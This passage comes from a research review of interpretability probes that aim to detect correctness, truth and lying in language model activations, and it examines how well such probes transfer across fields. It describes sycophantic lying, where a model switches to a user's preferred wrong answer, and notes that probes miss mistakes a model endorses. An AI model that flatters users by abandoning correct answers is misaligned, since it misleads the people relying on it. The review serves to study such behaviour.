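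Researchers would train the probe on ordinary explanations, where vocabulary and reasoning go together, and then test it on hundreds of texts like these. The probe would pick out the middle column if it detects vocabulary and the last column if it detects reasoning. Before the test, coders who don't know the purpose of the experiment should confirm what kind of reasoning each text contains. Every topic should appear in both columns, so that the probe can't succeed by associating monasteries with custom. Testing on a target field absent from the training data would show whether the probe works beyond the topics it has seen.

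The next step is to test whether the probe can predict a model's own explanations. Researchers would ask the model why nobles gave land to monasteries and apply the probe at the end of the question, before there is any answer text for the probe to pick up. The activations at that point are the same every time the model receives the question, so the probe can't predict any single answer. But it could predict what share of 30 answers will rest on an economic explanation, and it would have to do so better than a classifier that uses only the question's wording.

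Finally, researchers would steer the model while it explains the gifts. They would build an economic vector and a historical one in the same way, and compare both with random directions and with a plain instruction to reason as an economist. Before coding the answers, someone would reword them to remove economic terms, so that a change of vocabulary alone doesn't count. The economic vector should produce many more economic explanations than the historical one. The most telling test would be to subtract the economic vector when the question names no framework. If the model's usual economic explanations became rarer while its answers stayed coherent, that would be good evidence that it had been relying on that direction.

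As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for any of the three templates. Most of the methods exist, though. Jeong and colleagues have controlled for vocabulary in mathematics, Shi has tried new wording for moral questions, and Xu and Sun have compared rival steering vectors. These methods require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have for open models but not for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

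## Do internal signals of correctness work across fields?

Researchers can easily check whether a model got a trivia question right, but labeling which framework it is using is hard, so many have trained probes to predict correctness. If wrong answers produced the same pattern in a model's activations in every field, a probe trained on trivia could detect a confident mistake about medieval monasteries before any historian had checked it. If the pattern differed by field, researchers would need a new probe for each one, trained on answers that experts had already graded.

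### What is a truth direction?

Suppose researchers record a model's activations as it reads many true statements and many false ones. A *truth direction* is a direction along which the two groups separate. The simplest way to find one is

truth direction = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

The weights of a linear probe also form such a direction. Researchers score a new statement by how far its activations lie along it.

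To compare two directions, a and b, they use *cosine similarity*:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, an invented model with only two activations might have the truth direction (3, 4) in history, (4, 3) in physics and (4, −3) in arithmetic. Each direction has length 5, so the similarity between history and physics is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and a probe trained on history would probably work in physics too. The similarity between history and arithmetic is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. If right and wrong sums differ only along (4, −3), the history probe will give them the same average score.

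Some studies probe the truth of a statement researchers supply, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Others probe the correctness of an answer the model has just written, which matters more to a user.

### Separate directions for separate tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) probed the answers that Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini gave to seven sets of questions. Three sets covered general knowledge, two covered arithmetic, one covered reading comprehension and one covered biology.

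Probes trained on one general-knowledge set worked fairly well on the others, but they transferred poorly to and from biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. This similarity only moderately predicted how much accuracy a probe lost on a new task (a correlation of 0.59).

The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 would be low, but it would still mean the two tasks share something.

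Azizian and colleagues then trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially on every task, and a more complex probe did no better. They also tried to set a threshold that would let through at most 30 percent of the wrong answers in a new task. The ordinary probes let through 34 percent of the wrong answers on average, and only 52 percent of the right ones. The most cautious method let through 9 percent of the wrong answers, but only 24 percent of the right ones.

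### A spectrum of directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, working mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

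The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In *sycophantic lying*, the model answered a science or mathematics question, and then a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer asked it again. Ying and colleagues compared cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own. In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie. On this test, a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0 and one that tracked the instruction would score close to 1, so the probes did neither reliably.

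When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement and lie together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a model has directions of every degree of generality, from those that work everywhere to those that work for only one kind of truth. A probe trained on one kind may pick up a mixture of these directions.

They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor measure, because it counts all activations equally even though most hardly vary. Their version gives more weight to those that do:

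weighted similarity = (a · Σ · b) / √((a · Σ · a) × (b · Σ · b))

Σ is a table of how much each activation varies across the test statements and how much each pair varies together. Suppose the directions are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the two activations vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary similarity is −0.6. The weighted similarity is (100 − 4) / (100 + 4) = 0.92, because the directions have the same value for the first activation, which varies much more than the second. In the experiments, the weighted similarity accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for the ordinary similarity.

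That figure is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test statements. The probe trained on each kind of statement was nearly perfect on that kind, so any probe that gave similar scores had to do well too. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained in the target field. It therefore can't predict that a trivia probe will fail in history until historians have marked some answers, though it can explain the failure afterwards.

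### Logic and difficulty

The other two studies used simpler material and varied its form. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, the study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard.

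In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on such statements also worked on claims joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions from 57 subjects, and on trivia answers the model had written. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on those questions. On trivia, Bao and colleagues kept only the answers that a probe scored as more likely right than wrong, which raised accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. They discarded about 20 of every 100 answers, of which 16 were wrong, but kept another 29 wrong answers, almost two thirds of the mistakes.

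In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that such transfer can fail when statements take more steps to check. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts, but did much worse on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on similar statements with only two cities, which a model can check without really counting, did not help. That probe scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on such lists. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

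All the statements about cities drew on the same knowledge, so a probe can fail even within the field it was trained on. A probe can also work in a different field, as one trained on single sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simpler statements about cities. Longer statements were also harder in this study, so length could explain part of the pattern.

Poulis and colleagues also found that the result depends on the layer probed and the prompt used. In the early layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements got negated ones almost exactly backwards, but in the middle layers it got them right. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the truth directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to those found without the question. Two laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model if only one of them included the question.

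### How much of the conflict is real?

| | What counted as a domain | Models | What the probe judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Seven question sets, including biology and arithmetic | Three, up to 8 billion weights | The model's own answers |
| Ying and colleagues | Five kinds of truth, plus kinds of lying | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B | Mostly supplied statements, but the model's own answers for sycophancy |
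| Bao and colleagues | Topics, logical forms and question sets | Llama models, 7 to 70 billion weights | Supplied statements, then supplied and sampled answers |
| Poulis and colleagues | Facts, counting and arithmetic of rising difficulty | Four, 2 to 9 billion weights | Supplied statements |

The studies conflict least on joint training, although their conclusions sound opposed. Ying and colleagues succeeded with training data that included every domain they tested. Azizian and colleagues' joint probe failed when they left the tested task out of training, but performed nearly as well as probes trained on one task alone when they included it. Neither result shows that joint training produces a probe that works in an unseen field.

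But they interpret the success differently. In the invented model, adding the history direction (3, 4) to the arithmetic direction (4, −3) gives (7, 1), which separates true from false in both fields even though the two directions are orthogonal. Azizian and colleagues found that adding their separate probes together worked about as well as joint training, which is consistent with a general direction being a sum of field-specific ones. Ying and colleagues also think their general directions may be such combinations. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B, most field-specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly weakened it.

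Internal signals of correctness usually transfer well across fields when a model only has to recall or recognise a fact, and poorly when it has to calculate. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found the same division when predicting from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. In Llama 3.3 70B, an internal direction learned from trivia had an AUROC of 0.88 for questions about which country a city is in, but 0.50, or chance level, for mathematical word problems. On the city questions, it predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence, which scored 0.69.

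The difference between supplied statements and a model's own answers can't fully explain when probes transfer, because Cencerrado and colleagues probed a model's own performance and still found transfer between factual subjects. Model size can't fully explain it either, because a 70-billion-weight model failed on mathematics. Supplying the answers also doesn't guarantee transfer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models right and wrong answers from five question sets, and probes trained on one set had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on the others.

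The studies also use different standards. If a probe scores 0.65 on a new task where a probe trained on that task would score 0.85, Bao and colleagues would count the result as a success, while Azizian and colleagues would count it as a loss of 0.2.

These differences probably account for most of the conflict, but not for the biology result. The biology questions were the closest to a specialist field in the four studies, and calculation doesn't obviously explain why probes for them differed from the others. The exam questions covered 57 subjects, including history and law, but Bao and colleagues reported one result for all of them, so a failure in history could have gone unnoticed in the average.

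### The truth, or the model's opinion?

A probe that transfers may still be detecting something other than correctness. Vocabulary is the easiest alternative to rule out. In an earlier study by Marks and Tegmark, probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 on Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the wording scored 0.49 on the same test.

An experiment can also prevent a probe from relying on other clues, such as the length of an answer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the word was accurate. Right and wrong answers received each word equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict this on its own. Probes trained this way on trivia did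 better than conventional ones in five of six tests on other question sets. The AUROCs were still modest, at 0.57 to 0.74, and the models had no more than about 3 billion weights.

A probe might also detect how hard a question is for models in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted one model's correctness from another model's activations, often about as well as from its own. When only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations predicted its correctness slightly but consistently better on factual questions, and no better on mathematics.

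The most worrying alternative is that the probe detects whether the model believes its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated belief from correctness in four models with up to 14 billion weights. Each model answered mathematics and film questions several times, then said whether it believed one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers to the same question. Lu kept the pairs where the model was confident in both judgements. The useful cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, because a probe that detects correctness should score the right answers higher, while one that detects belief should score the wrong answers higher.

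Lu derived one direction from the models' judgements and another from the correctness of their answers, then tested whether each transferred between mathematics and films. On mistakes the model endorsed and right answers it rejected, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement in all eight transfers, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance every time, with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44. Even a direction trained only on whether answers were right or wrong ranked the endorsed mistakes above the rejected right answers.

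When a model endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, as it usually does, a probe for belief also works as a probe for correctness. Such a probe is most likely to miss mistakes that the model endorses, and confident answers outside the model's competence are usually mistakes of this kind. Lu deliberately selected cases where endorsement and correctness conflict and tested only linear directions, so the results don't show how often probes fail in ordinary use.

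### Questions without an agreed answer

Contested questions have no agreed answers on which to train or test a probe, and the studies avoided them. Ying and colleagues removed ambiguous statements, and their ethical examples described behaviour that people generally approve or disapprove of.

Researchers could still apply a probe trained on settled questions, and it might give a 90 percent probability to the claim that human generosity could not have evolved without group selection. That score may reflect the model's inclination to endorse the claim, as Lu's results suggest, and it may also reflect how common the claim is in the training text. Bao and colleagues warn that truth probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, that a probe may track truth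 from someone else's perspective. Under any of these readings, the score would not show whether the claim is true or how many biologists accept it. A 10 percent probability for the opposite claim would show only that the probe is consistent.

If the probe gave a probability near 50 percent for a claim the model had stated with 95 percent confidence, the mismatch would be a reason to suspect overconfidence, provided that the probe was well calibrated on settled questions about evolution. But the 50 percent could mean either that the model has learned too little or that it has learned about the dispute, which are the two senses of domain depth discussed earlier. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, train probes with a third label, "neither", so that the probe doesn't have to classify every statement as true or false. However, the paper defines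 truth by what the model has learned, so the label doesn't measure disagreement among experts.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests judging a statement by its confidence instead of its truth when evaluators cannot settle the question. It would count it as negligent to assert flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but would allow a suitably hedged version. A probe could support this approach if researchers trained it on the spread of experts' votes rather than on true/false labels. They would have to test the probe on fields left out of the training and compare it with asking the model how experts would vote.

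Even a perfect correctness probe would miss unwarranted carry-over if every statement in the answer were true. This could happen with the economic explanation of Washington's tipping law.
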